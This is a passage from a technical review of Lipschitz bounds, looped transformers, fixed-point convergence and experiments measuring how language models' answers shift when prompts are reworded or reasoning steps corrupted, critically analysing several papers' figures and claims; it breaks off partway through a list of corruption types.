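The smaller language models learned to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare. A three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 predicted 60 per cent of characters correctly and reached a validation loss of 1.29. The best loss, 1.20, came from a model with a bound of about 6. A published baseline had a loss of 1.47, although it was larger and trained for more steps. Newhouse and colleagues caution that this baseline may not have been tuned carefully, and it used AdamW. The results therefore show that a small transformer can do well with a small bound,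 but not that the constraint improved learning.

They then trained 145-million-parameter models on internet text, starting from a heavily optimized reproduction of GPT-2. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, so it cannot be compared with the Shakespeare figure, which measures accuracy on individual text characters.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
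|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| σ = 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| σ = 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| σ = 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| σ = 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer design | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

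The model with a bound of 10 was right about half as often as the baseline. Matching the baseline's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. A model with a higher bound also does not always have larger activations. Among the three models with σ = 8, the one with the middle bound has the largest activation.

The constrained models trained stably without layer normalization and other common stabilizers, while the same architecture without weight constraints diverged. Spectral normalization enforced the limit σ only approximately, and some weight norms exceeded it by around 10 per cent.

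Even a bound of 10 may be too high to guarantee that a small change in the input leaves the model's next token the same. Suppose the input changes by an RMS norm of 0.01, so the output scores change by an RMS norm of at most 0.1. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the RMS norm averages over all their scores. If the whole change fell on one token, its score could move by 0.1 × √50,000, or about 22, which could easily change which token scores highest.

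The size of a bound also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by 10²⁶⁴ would reduce the largest bound in the table to 1 without changing which token ranks first. It would also shrink the gap between the top two scores by the same factor, so the model would be no more robust. A bound therefore indicates robustness only when compared with that gap.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) bounds how fast a classifier's margin, the lead of the correct answer over its rivals, can change with the input. It does this by multiplying together the limits that Muon's weight decay places on each layer. With λ = 0.1, each limit is at least 10, so ten layers contribute a factor of at least 10¹⁰. If the input change is bounded separately in each of d entries, the margin bound also grows by a factor of √d, or about 55 for a small colour image with 3,072 values. The bound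 is easy to compute, but with ordinary weight decay it may be too loose to guarantee anything useful.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ allows

A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ allows the output to change by 10²⁵⁸ when the input embeddings change by one millionth. But the same calculation also limits the size of the hidden states. With 24 residual branches and all weight norms at 16, the last hidden state has an RMS norm of at most about 10²⁰, so two such states can be at most about 2 × 10²⁰ apart, whatever the inputs.

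The Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ therefore adds nothing for this change, or for any other change a user could make to a prompt. Before the final readout, it is tighter than the length limit only for input changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁴⁴, while the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

Most of the network's bound comes from attention. The bound on each attention layer multiplies the greatest possible length of the values by that of the queries or keys, so it contains the square of the greatest possible length of the hidden states. Before the last attention layer, that length is about 10¹⁸ and its square about 10³⁷. The network's bound multiplies this square by similar factors from the earlier layers.

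The actual states stayed far below these limits. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160 in magnitude, so no hidden state had an RMS norm above 160, and any two hidden states differed by at most 320 in any entry. The network could still be sensitive, because a tiny change in the input could move an entry from −160 to 160. But a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is not evidence that such a change exists. Evidence would be two similar inputs with very different outputs, or a large local Lipschitz constant measured at an actual input.

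Even the Shakespeare model's bound of 2 would be of little use as a state constant γ, because a difference could double with every generated token.

### Loops that run to a fixed point

In a looped model, the step map f is the repeated block of layers. Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, define their output as the fixed point of such a block and use a numerical solver to find it. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) studies loops without a solver, where the block's design and training determine whether the state converges.

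Labovich also gives an exact formula for how the fixed point responds to a small change in the question. Let J be the Jacobian of the block with respect to the state, taken at the fixed point, and B the Jacobian with respect to the question. If the spectral radius of J is below 1, a small change δ in the question moves the fixed point by

(I − J)⁻¹Bδ.

For f(h, x) = −0.8h + x, J is −0.8 and B is 1, so the fixed point moves by δ/1.8, or about 0.56δ. The output change of this map settled at the same value earlier, while the Lipschitz bound approached 5‖δ‖. The formula keeps the sign of J, which the bound ignores. If J were 0.99, the fixed point would move by 100δ. A loop can therefore converge on every question and still be very sensitive to wording.

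A contraction without input injection sends every question to the same fixed point. A loop that does not contract everywhere can have several fixed points, but Labovich proves that they are isolated for almost all settings of the weights. The question can then only determine which point in a predetermined set the loop reaches.

The effect was largest on running sums over strings of bits. Labovich trained small loops on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. The best loops with input injection solved nearly all of the long strings, while no configuration without it solved any.

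Normalizing the state at the end of each pass also helped. The best normalized loops beat the best unnormalized ones by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess problems. On sudoku, every state that converged had a spectral radius below 1, and leaving the normalization out of the calculation raised it substantially. Loops that added each update to the unchanged old state, with normalization only inside the block, never converged on sudoku. This direct path helps ordinary transformers train, but it can make a loop harder to stabilize.

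### Fixed points, cycles and drift in language models

In February 2025, Geiping and colleagues applied this design to language modelling in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, which introduced the model Huginn. The first layers encode the text. A middle block then repeatedly updates a random starting state, taking the encoded text as input on every pass, and the last layers turn the final state into token probabilities. The number of passes varied at random during training.

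*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) reports that Geiping and colleagues found this kind of looped model unstable at large scale and added normalization before and after each part of the looped block. The normalization keeps the states from growing without limit, but it does not make the block a contraction, because it can enlarge small differences between states.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* tests whether the states of trained models settle. The researchers gave four models 256 grade-school math problems and measured how far each state was from the state after 128 passes. In Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted into a looped model, the distance shrank quickly. In Ouro, which has no input injection, the state kept drifting.

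In the models that settle, each layer in the looped block has its own fixed point, so the state moves through the same sequence of points on every pass. Recording the state after every layer therefore shows a closed cycle, even though the state is the same at the end of each pass. Geiping and colleagues had also observed states that orbit without settling and states that keep drifting, but in the later analysis the vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point.

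Such measurements follow one run at a time, so they do not give γ, which limits the distance between any two runs. A run can settle even when the bound on γ is above 1, as the eight-number loop from *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* did at a gain of 0.25. The loop's state approached the fixed point along a curved path, and its steps grew briefly around the eighth pass before shrinking again.

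Convergence appears to matter when a model runs for more passes than it did in training. Earlier tests found that extra passes made Ouro worse, while Huginn's performance stayed level or improved. These models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions of a small Parcae model that differed only in ρ, the factor by which each pass directly multiplies the old state. Training used about 8 passes on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing beyond that range and predictions got worse. With ρ = 0.25, the state and predictions both remained stable up to 128 passes.

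In the same analysis, randomly initialized loops without input injection were all unstable, whatever their normalization. Injection stabilized most designs, but not the one that Ouro uses. Injection helps stability partly because the usual method also multiplies the old state by a matrix. In three models converted into loops, this matrix had a spectral radius between 0.45 and 0.52 after training, although nothing had forced it below 1.

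### Stabilizing the loop by design

Parcae does force it below 1. Prairie and colleagues write one pass as

h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e),

where e is the encoded question, A and B are matrices, and R contains the attention and feedforward layers. They make A diagonal and write each of its entries as the exponential of a negative number, which always lies between 0 and 1. For example, an exponent of −1 gives 0.37.

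This keeps the linear part of the loop stable at any learning rate. Prairie and colleagues tested three designs at five learning rates each. The design without residual normalization trained successfully at one rate, the normalized design at two, and Parcae at all five. In the runs of the unconstrained design that diverged, the spectral radius of A had reached 1 or more.

Parcae's constraint does not apply to R. By the addition rule that Luo and colleagues prove, the state constant of the whole pass is at most ‖A‖ plus the state constant of R. This bound can be far above 1. For example, the linear term of the loop h → 0.5h + tanh(3h) multiplies the old state by only 0.5, and the state can never settle outside −2 to 2. But the loop's slope at 0 is 3.5, and two runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end near 2 and −2. The constraint therefore does not prove that γ is below 1, even though the states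 observed in the trained model do settle.

This partial constraint did not reduce accuracy. At about 100 million parameters, Parcae had a validation perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 13.59, compared with 14.23 for a looped model of Huginn's design. At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae beat an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, by 2.99 points on a collection of benchmarks. However, Parcae used more computation because it ran some of its layers several times.

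Scaling the residual branches is another way to stabilize a loop. *Loop-μP* (2026) examines a 12-layer block at the start of training. When the model repeats the block N times, the state keeps a steady size only if each branch is scaled by 1/N. When N blocks have independent weights, 1/√N is enough. This is plausibly because repeated blocks tend to push the state in the same direction, while the updates of independent blocks partly cancel. The result concerns the size of the state, not the distance between two runs.

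*Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) gives a condition under which the whole looped block contracts. It assumes that the input and the state each have a norm of at most 1, taken over all tokens together. If 100 token vectors have equal length, each can be at most 0.1 long, far below the 140 to 150 that Wang and colleagues typically measured in language models. The condition may hold for a small model designed around it, but it cannot explain why ordinary language models settle.

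### Enough contraction to settle

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, also derive a contraction condition. Their block multiplies its output by a learned factor α before adding the question again. If the layers inside the block have a Lipschitz constant of λ, the whole pass has a Lipschitz constant of at most αλ with respect to the state, and the loop contracts when αλ is below 1. With α = 0.1, this condition holds when λ is below 10.

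This condition is not enforced, because a loop that contracts too strongly can represent fewer functions. Instead, α starts small and is adjusted during training. Starting with a smaller α gave better results, so some contraction helped. But for some inputs, the state oscillated around a fixed point without reaching it.

Movahedi and colleagues stop the oscillation by averaging each new state with the old one. For example, the loop f(z) = −1.2z + 2.2 has a fixed point at 1, but starting from 2 it gives −0.2, then 2.44, and moves further away with every pass. Averaging the old and new values equally gives 0.9, then 1.01, and the state converges. The fixed point stays the same because averaging a point with itself changes nothing. This method works for eigenvalues of the Jacobian whose real part is below 1. It cannot help with a slope of 1.2, because equal averaging only reduces that slope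 to 1.1.

The resulting model stops once its state has almost stopped changing. With 7 million parameters, it solved 94.2 per cent of a set of hard sudoku puzzles, while the Tiny Reasoning Model, a looped model of the same size, reportedly solved 74.7 per cent. It also scored higher on mazes (87.0 against 85.3 per cent) and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 (47.5 against 44.6 per cent), but lower on ARC-AGI-2 (6.2 against 7.8 per cent). The two designs differ in several respects, so these scores do not isolate the effect of convergence. The tests cover only puzzles and other algorithmic tasks, not natural language.

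One of these tasks was to track rearrangements of five objects, which a contracting step that reads one rearrangement at a time cannot do. After training on sequences of 32 rearrangements, the model solved at least 98 per cent of sequences of 128 in both versions of the task. It used more passes for longer sequences, so this does not conflict with He and colleagues' result, which concerns a fixed number of passes.

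Parity shows how a loop can settle on such a task without contracting. Let the state hold one number h_k for every position in the string, and let x_k be −1 for a bit of 1 and +1 for a bit of 0. On every pass, the loop replaces all the numbers at once using

h_k ← x_k · h_(k−1), with h_0 = 1.

For the string 101, the x values are −1, 1 and −1. Starting from (1, 1, 1), the state becomes (−1, 1, −1), then (−1, −1, −1), then (−1, −1, 1). The last state is correct, because the first bit and the first two bits each contain an odd number of ones, and all three bits contain an even number. Further passes do not change it.

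A difference between two states moves one position to the right on each pass and disappears after the last position, so for a string of n bits it is gone after at most n passes. It can keep its full size until then, so γ is 1 and the loop is not a contraction in the 2-norm or the ∞-norm. Changing the first bit of the string, by contrast, reverses every number in the fixed point, and more passes do not undo this.

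## Experiments that reword the question and estimate the constants

Ordinary language models have no built-in limit on their Lipschitz constants, and the proved bounds for attention are usually far above 1. Researchers can still change a prompt, run the model again and compare the answers. This measures how sensitive the model is to changes in the prompts tested, but a value for γ or C must also hold for untested prompts.

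### Four models and many instructions

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama2-7b and Llama3.1-8b are general models tuned to follow instructions. The other two, Llama-R1-8b and Qwen3-8b, write long chains of thought. Llama-R1-8b is a version of Llama3.1 distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-8b ran in its "thinking" mode. The questions came from MATH (500 competition problems), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options).

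To vary the input, the researchers collected prompts from TextGrad, OPRO and CFPO, three methods that automatically rewrite instructions to improve a model's accuracy. Each pairing of model and dataset had between 11 and 29 prompts. Only the instructions around the questions changed. Some new instructions may have changed the task as well as the wording. For example, the original GPQA prompt includes advice to answer simple problems directly and work through complex ones in numbered steps, so a prompt without this advice could lead to a different kind of reasoning.

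Each model answered each prompt once at temperature 0, which means it always chose the most likely token. Random sampling therefore did not contribute to the differences between answers.

Wang and colleagues summarize these differences as output fluctuation (OF). If M prompts lead to several distinct answers, and p_i is the share of prompts that lead to answer i, then

OF = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + …) / log₂ M.

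OF is 0 if all answers are the same and 1 if all are different. If 12 of 16 prompts lead to one answer and the other 4 lead to another, OF is 0.81/4, or about 0.20.

OF does not depend on whether the answers are correct or how far apart they are. Sixteen identical wrong answers have an OF of 0, and the answers 182 and 183 count as no closer than 182 and 9,000. The output change ε_K in the bound is a difference between two vectors, so OF cannot replace it.

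### Output fluctuation by model

The table gives the average accuracy over all prompts, followed by OF.

| Model | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 14.2%, 0.475 | 11.2%, 0.622 | 17.5%, 0.509 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 45.8%, 0.366 | 41.0%, 0.350 | 26.6%, 0.467 |
| Llama-R1-8b | 64.8%, 0.158 | 44.8%, 0.292 | 28.5%, 0.371 |
| Qwen3-8b | 77.2%, 0.097 | 46.9%, 0.162 | 37.3%, 0.214 |

On every dataset, the more accurate models also had a lower OF. OF depends on the number of prompts, which differed between models. An even split between two answers gives an OF of 0.28 with the 12 GPQA prompts used for Qwen3-8b, but 0.23 with the 20 used for Llama3.1-8b. This difference cannot explain the ranking, because it raises the OF of Qwen3-8b, the more stable model. When Wang and colleagues gave all four models the same prompts, the ranking did not change.

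Accuracy and OF are partly linked by arithmetic, because correct answers to the same question agree with each other. If nine of ten prompts lead to the correct answer, OF is 0.14, but if only two do, it can be as high as 0.94. Models with the same accuracy can still differ in OF. On a set of Amazon reviews, Llama3.1-8b and Qwen3-8b both averaged 61.1 per cent accuracy, but OF was 0.271 for Llama3.1-8b and 0.201 for Qwen3-8b.

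OF also seems to include failures to give a valid answer. If 20 answers are all chosen from four letters, OF cannot exceed 2/log₂ 20, or 0.463. The reported average for Llama3.1-8b on GPQA is 0.467, so if the reported number of prompts is right, some answers must have been outside those four letters. Llama2-7b's accuracy of 17.5 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from random choice, also suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

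A second measure is closer to the distance in the theory. Wang and colleagues converted each answer into a vector with a small text encoder and averaged the vectors' distances from their mean. On MATH, this average was 23 per cent lower for Qwen3-8b (0.653) than for Llama2-7b (0.851), while OF was 80 per cent lower. The models rank in the same order on both measures.

### Correlations with distance and vector length

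Wang and colleagues also compared questions by measuring how far the embeddings of each question's different prompts lay from their mean. The correlation between this distance and OF was 0.619, so a straight line accounts for about 38 per cent of the variation in OF. Most distances were below 0.1, where OF varied widely. Above 0.2, OF levelled off, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the number of prompts limiting how high OF can go.

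They take the correlation as support for Theorem 1, in which a larger perturbation allows a larger output change. A function with no Lipschitz constant could produce the same correlation. One example is a function that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for all others. Widely spaced inputs are more likely to lie on both sides of the jump than closely spaced ones, so the outputs vary more as the spacing grows.

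OF had a correlation of 0.506 with the norm of the input embedding and 0.229 with the norm of the final hidden state. These figures combine all models and datasets, and the models differ in both the size of their vectors and their average OF. If one model had input norms around 20 and an OF of 0.1, and another had norms around 60 and an OF of 0.5, the combined data would show a strong correlation even if norm and OF were unrelated within each model. The input-norm correlation was between 0.415 and 0.634 within individual datasets, but these values still combine the four models.

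Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation for hidden states is low because, in the theory, γ depends on the upper limit of the norm and not on its value for a particular question. If so, comparing questions with different norms cannot test the theorem, and a high correlation would not have confirmed it either.

### Output fluctuation and the number of steps

OF generally fell as the number of written steps rose. The exception was single-step chains, which had a fairly low OF. Wang and colleagues attribute this to easy questions that need little reasoning.

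Chain length varies with both the model and the question. Llama-R1-8b and Qwen3-8b are the more stable models and also write long chains, so if all models are plotted together, OF can fall with length even if length has no effect within any one model. Difficulty probably has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues note that longer chains often belong to harder questions, where one would expect less agreement, so difficulty could hide a stabilizing effect of length.

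In a second experiment, the researchers added the instruction "You MUST reason in exactly K steps", with K from 1 to 16. OF fell at first and then settled at a fairly stable level. This is better evidence, because the researchers chose the number of steps. However, the models did not always follow the instruction, and the analysis grouped answers by the number of steps written, so the models' behavior still affected which answers ended up in which group. Grouping by the requested number would have avoided this.

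Telling a model to write more steps also does not necessarily make it reason more. The model can split the same calculation into shorter lines, which changes γ and C for each line. The K-step bound can be used to compare different values of K only when γ and C are fixed.

Wang and colleagues interpret the levelling as confirmation that even an infinite chain cannot remove the effect of a perturbation, but sixteen steps cannot establish what happens in an infinite chain. OF also moved in the opposite direction from the proved bound, falling towards its final level, while the bound rises towards its limit as K grows.

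OF can fall while the bound rises, because the bound limits how far apart two states can be and OF counts how often the final answers differ. Suppose several prompts ask for 7 × 26. Without written steps, a model might guess 172, 182 or 192, depending on the prompt. With steps, one chain might add 7 × 20 and 7 × 6, and another might add 7 to 7 × 25. Their texts and hidden states differ considerably, but both end in 182, so OF is 0. In this example, longer reasoning makes the model more accurate without bringing the states closer together.

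### When a new wording changes the chain

Rewording can also affect how many steps a model writes. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, tested six code-writing models on the benchmarks MHPP and BigCodeBench, with and without a chain of thought. They altered characters, words or sentences in each task description and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

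Whether a chain of thought made the models more robust depended on the model, the task and the type of change. Liu and colleagues describe chains as fairly resilient to structural changes in the description but fragile under character-level noise.

They found that altering the description could lengthen the chain, make it branch into a different approach or simplify it. These changes often accompanied failure. The K-step bound assumes that both runs have the same number of steps, so it does not directly cover a perturbation that lengthens one of them. Such lengthening also complicates any comparison of OF with chain length, because a long chain can be a sign that the wording has already disturbed the reasoning.

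In one example, irregular capital letters changed how Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct approached a scheduling problem. Given the original text, the model put all the tasks in a queue, shortest first, but with the altered capitals it tracked the current time and chose among the tasks that had already arrived.

As printed, neither program appears to be correct. The original ignores the tasks' starting times. The second never removes a finished task from its list, so its loop would not end, but its approach follows the problem description more closely. A large change in the reasoning therefore does not always make it worse.

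Liu and colleagues also tested whether early uncertainty about the next token predicts failure, and they report an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Early uncertainty was more useful for locating where a chain had become unstable.

### Choosing prompts by vector length

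Wang and colleagues used their theory to choose a prompt for each question. The linear-attention theorem guarantees that the model tolerates larger perturbations when the norms of the input and the hidden state are smaller, so they ran every available prompt on each question and chose the one with the smallest product of the two norms.

The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of the original prompt and of the best competing prompt optimizer in each setting.

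| Model and dataset | Original prompt | Best competing optimizer | Smallest norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8b, MATH | 46.8 | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| Llama3.1-8b, MMLU-Pro | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama3.1-8b, GPQA | 23.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-8b, MATH | 77.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8b, MMLU-Pro | 42.3 | 45.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-8b, GPQA | 37.1 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

In a conference slide, Wang and colleagues say that their method outperforms the baselines by 1.5. This matches its average lead of 1.5 percentage points over the best competing optimizer. Most of that lead comes from two of the six settings. Two others show no difference, and the 0.2-point lead on MATH is one question out of 500.

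The method also requires a lot of computation. It uses the hidden state at the end of the chain, so the model must write a complete answer for every candidate prompt before a prompt can be chosen. One could simply take the most common of these answers, but the comparison does not include a majority vote.

The results suggest that small norms might be useful for choosing prompts. The experiment did not test whether small norms make a model more robust, because it measured accuracy rather than OF. A prompt can also lead to a very stable but wrong answer.

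### The fitted values of γ

The claim that γ is below 1 rests on a fit to the experimental data and on two earlier works, neither of which mentions chains of thought in its title. *BERT Loses Patience* (2020) is about early exit, in which a network stops computing before its last layer, so any steps there are layers, not lines of reasoning. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) is about convergence in small language models, and "convergence" usually refers to training.

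The two works that Wang and colleagues cite for Lipschitz continuity itself offer little more support. One introduced LipsFormer, whose designers had to change the transformer's components to make them Lipschitz. The other's title refers to the Lipschitz continuity of functions that a transformer learns from examples in its prompt, a different property from the continuity of its reasoning steps.

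For the fit, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between inputs and between final states for chains of different lengths. They then treated Theorem 1 as an equation,

‖ε_K‖ = (A γ^K + C (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) ‖δ‖,

and chose the γ that minimized the squared errors.

| Fitted γ | Qwen3-8b | Llama-R1-8b | Llama3.1-8b | Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.754 | 0.879 | 0.476 | 0.662 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.744 | 0.896 | 0.218 | 0.892 |
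| GPQA | 0.015 | 0.871 | 0.014 | 0.671 |

All twelve values are below 1, but this does not show that the models' steps contract. Theorem 1 gives an upper limit, and actual changes can be far below it, so a fit to them describes typical behaviour rather than the worst case that γ has to cover. For example, the parity step h_k = x_k · tanh(3h_(k−1)) has a state constant of 3, but fitting γ only to small disturbances around its valid states, near 0.995 and −0.995, would give about 0.03.

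Bounded hidden states can also make the fitted γ less than 1. Most hidden-state norms in these experiments were between 140 and 150, so two such states can be at most 300 apart, and a difference between them must eventually level off, however quickly it grows at first. For a positive C, the formula levels off only if γ is below 1. In the loop h → 0.5h + tanh(3h), for example, two runs that start close together separate only until they are about 4 apart, so a fit to long runs would give a γ below 1 even though the true Lipschitz constant is 3.5.

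The other two constants, A and C, also matter, but Wang and colleagues do not report them. If the output change is always five times the input change, whatever the number of steps, the formula fits perfectly with A = 5 and either γ = 0.8 and C = 1 or γ = 0.2 and C = 4. Such data cannot determine γ if all three constants are free.

The very low values are hard to accept as state constants. With γ = 0.014, the difference between the states of two runs on the same question would shrink by at least 98.6 per cent in a single step. A model that has written 140 as an intermediate result would be in almost the same state one step later as a model that has written 150, even though the next step often has to depend on that number.

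The fitted values also do not predict which model is more stable. Llama3.1-8b has a lower γ than Llama-R1-8b on all three datasets, but a higher OF on all three. The γ for Llama3.1-8b ranges from 0.014 to 0.476 across datasets, whereas a single constant for the model would have to be at least as large as the highest value needed on any of them.

A more direct test would keep the question fixed, change the state slightly after one step and measure the resulting difference after the next step. Each trial would give one ratio of output distance to input distance, with no need to assume values for A and C.

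### What a sampled ratio can establish

The Lipschitz constant γ is at least as large as the ratio of output distance to input distance for any pair of inputs, so the largest sampled ratio is a lower bound on γ. An average or percentile of the sampled ratios is usually a weaker bound. One pair with a ratio of 1.3 would prove that γ is at least 1.3 and that the step is not a contraction, but a thousand pairs with ratios below 0.9 would not prove that γ is below 0.9, because an untested pair could have a higher ratio.

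The error in such an estimate can be larger when steep regions are rarer. For example, tanh(100x) is nearly flat outside a narrow band. Twenty random inputs between −10 and 10 would all miss the steep part about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimate would then be at least 5,000 times too low. Searching for large ratios would do better than random sampling, but it also gives only a lower bound.

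Random samples do support a weaker conclusion. If 100 independent pairs all have ratios below 0.9, one can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3 per cent of pairs drawn the same way exceed 0.9. But if each of 50 steps in a chain independently had a 3 per cent chance of exceeding 0.9, at least one would do so in 78 per cent of chains. The sample puts no limit on the ratio at such a step, which might enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.1 or 1,000.

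### Smoothness of continuation values

Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, estimate a different kind of Lipschitz constant. Their method generates text by exploring more candidate tokens when the model is uncertain and fewer when it is confident. To show that this is efficient, they assume that if two tokens lead to similar probabilities for the token after them, their best continuations also have similar values. A continuation's value is based on its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it.

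The experiment used 100 prompts, 25 each from two mathematics collections, one programming collection and one science collection. Each trial added small random changes to the prompt embeddings and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved and how much the log-likelihood of the continuation changed. The ratio of the second measurement to the first had a 95th percentile of about 1.5, while a line fitted through the origin had a slope of about 0.04.

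Evans and colleagues conclude that the assumption is realistic, but 5 per cent of the ratios were above 1.5, nearly 40 times the fitted slope, and the paper doesn't report the largest ratio. A fitted slope can be small even when some ratios are very large. Suppose that one trial changes the probabilities by 0.5 and the value by 0.02, a ratio of 0.04, and another changes the probabilities by 0.001 and the value by 0.1, a ratio of 100. The fitted slope is still about 0.04, because the trial with the larger probability change has far more weight in the fit.

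Neither estimate can serve as γ or C. Both quantities in the ratio are effects of the same change to the prompt, so the ratio can be small even when the model is very sensitive to its prompt. In the first of the two trials above, a tiny change in the embeddings could have caused the large 0.5 shift in the probabilities, and the ratio would still be 0.04.

The experiment also tested an easier case than the proof requires. It changed embeddings only slightly, while the proof compares continuations that begin with different tokens, which can lead to very different probabilities.

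### Flat regions and steep boundaries

Random samples are especially likely to miss the steepest places if a model's output changes little around most inputs but quickly between them. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found this pattern in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers gave a model two prompts and recorded each one's hidden state at the last token after the first layer. They then replaced that state with each of 50 evenly spaced points along the straight line from one recorded state to the other, and measured how far the final hidden state had moved for each one.

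The model's output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again as its internal state was moved from the one for "The house at the end of the street was very" to the one for "The house at the end of the street was in". The output changed at a nearly constant rate between the states for two sentences that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust". Janiak and colleagues interpret this as evidence of "stable regions", each containing states with similar predictions.

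On 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the jumps were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. In untrained models, the output changed almost evenly along the line. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

Small random changes around a real prompt will mostly stay inside a stable region and give low ratios of output change to input change, while the Lipschitz constant depends on the steeper change at the region's boundary. Suppose 96 per cent of the output change along a line between two prompts occurs in the middle tenth. The slope there is 9.6 times the average, and the slope elsewhere is less than 0.05 times the average. Sampling near either end would underestimate the steepest slope by a factor of more than 200.

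The grid also limits how steep a slope the experiment can detect. If 50 evenly spaced points cover the interval from 0 to 1 and the output distance jumps by 1 between two neighboring points, the measured slope is 49, even if the real jump is much more abrupt.

Most of the mixed states may never arise from text, so steep boundaries do not prove that ordinary rewordings have large effects. A Lipschitz constant computed only over states that text can produce might be lower. But the experiments change one layer's state at one position, while a chain of thought produces many new states. No one knows in advance how close those states will come to a boundary.

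### Systematic shifts from formatting

A model can also react to many rewordings in the same way. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied formatting changes, such as replacing "Sentence 1:" with "Sentence [I]-", and text changes, such as typing errors and invisible characters. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on classification tasks in which the first generated token was the answer, so the experiments involve no chain of thought.

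The effect of formatting changes on Llama's accuracy varied widely across 24 tasks. Accuracy fell by 55 percentage points on one question-answering task but rose on eight others. The researchers' main analysis includes only tasks where accuracy was good on the original prompts and dropped by more than 1 per cent, so its average losses are higher than they would be for an unselected set of tasks.

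On one task, Zhou and colleagues measured 4,096 values in Llama's final hidden state. For many of them, the average over altered prompts differed from the value for the original prompt, so altering the prompt had shifted these values in a consistent direction instead of scattering them evenly around the original.

From this they argue that a small Lipschitz constant alone does not make a model robust, because the average shift may remain large. In their formula, an output can be expected to stay within

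b + cL √(2n ln(2m/φ))

of its original value. Here b is the largest average shift, L the output's Lipschitz constant, n the number of input entries, c the most that any entry can change, m the number of prompts and φ the accepted probability of failure. Lowering L shrinks only the second term.

But L also limits b. If 4,096 entries each change by at most 0.01, the input moves by at most 0.64 in the 2-norm. With L = 1, neither an output nor its average can then move by more than 0.64. Halving L halves both limits. For one prompt and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives b + 1.74, weaker than the direct limit of 0.64. The argument of Zhou and colleagues therefore holds only in the narrower sense that a seemingly small constant can still permit a shift large enough to change the answer.

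Zhou and colleagues report no measured Lipschitz constant for any of the models, but one of their corrections shows that accuracy under rewording can change while the constant stays the same. They subtracted a fixed number from each of the model's answer scores to compensate for the average shift. On a task that asks which of two options keeps a short story consistent, this raised Llama's accuracy on reformatted prompts by 11.1 points and lowered its accuracy on the original prompts by 10.1 points. Subtracting a fixed number does not change the distance between any two outputs, so the Lipschitz constant does not change either.

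## Experiments that corrupt a reasoning step

Researchers can put an error into the chain of thought at step j instead of rewording the question. Under the Lipschitz assumption, the resulting difference at step K is at most γ^(K−j) times the difference at step j.

If γ is below 1, an early error has more steps to fade than a late one. In a chain of 20 steps with γ = 0.8, at most 3.5 per cent of an error at step 5 remains at the end, compared with at most 33 per cent of an error at step 15. If γ is 1 or more, the formula does not imply that errors fade.

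This prediction requires h to contain everything that later steps use from the chain. Wang and colleagues use a last-layer vector as h, but the wrong line also stays in the text, and attention can return to it at any later step, so the error can enter repeatedly, as a change in the question does. If h is instead the whole text, γ cannot be below 1, because each step copies the old text and adds to it, and the wrong line keeps the two runs at least as far apart as before. A written chain can therefore contract only in some smaller summary of the state, such as the part that determines the answer.

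### Five kinds of corruption

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 language models grade-school math problems from the GSM8K collection. Each problem came with a partial solution for the model to complete. The researchers corrupted the last step of this partial solution in five ways:

- *Arithmetic error.* A calculation gets a wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15.
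- *Unit conversion.* A correct result appears in a different unit, such as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes.
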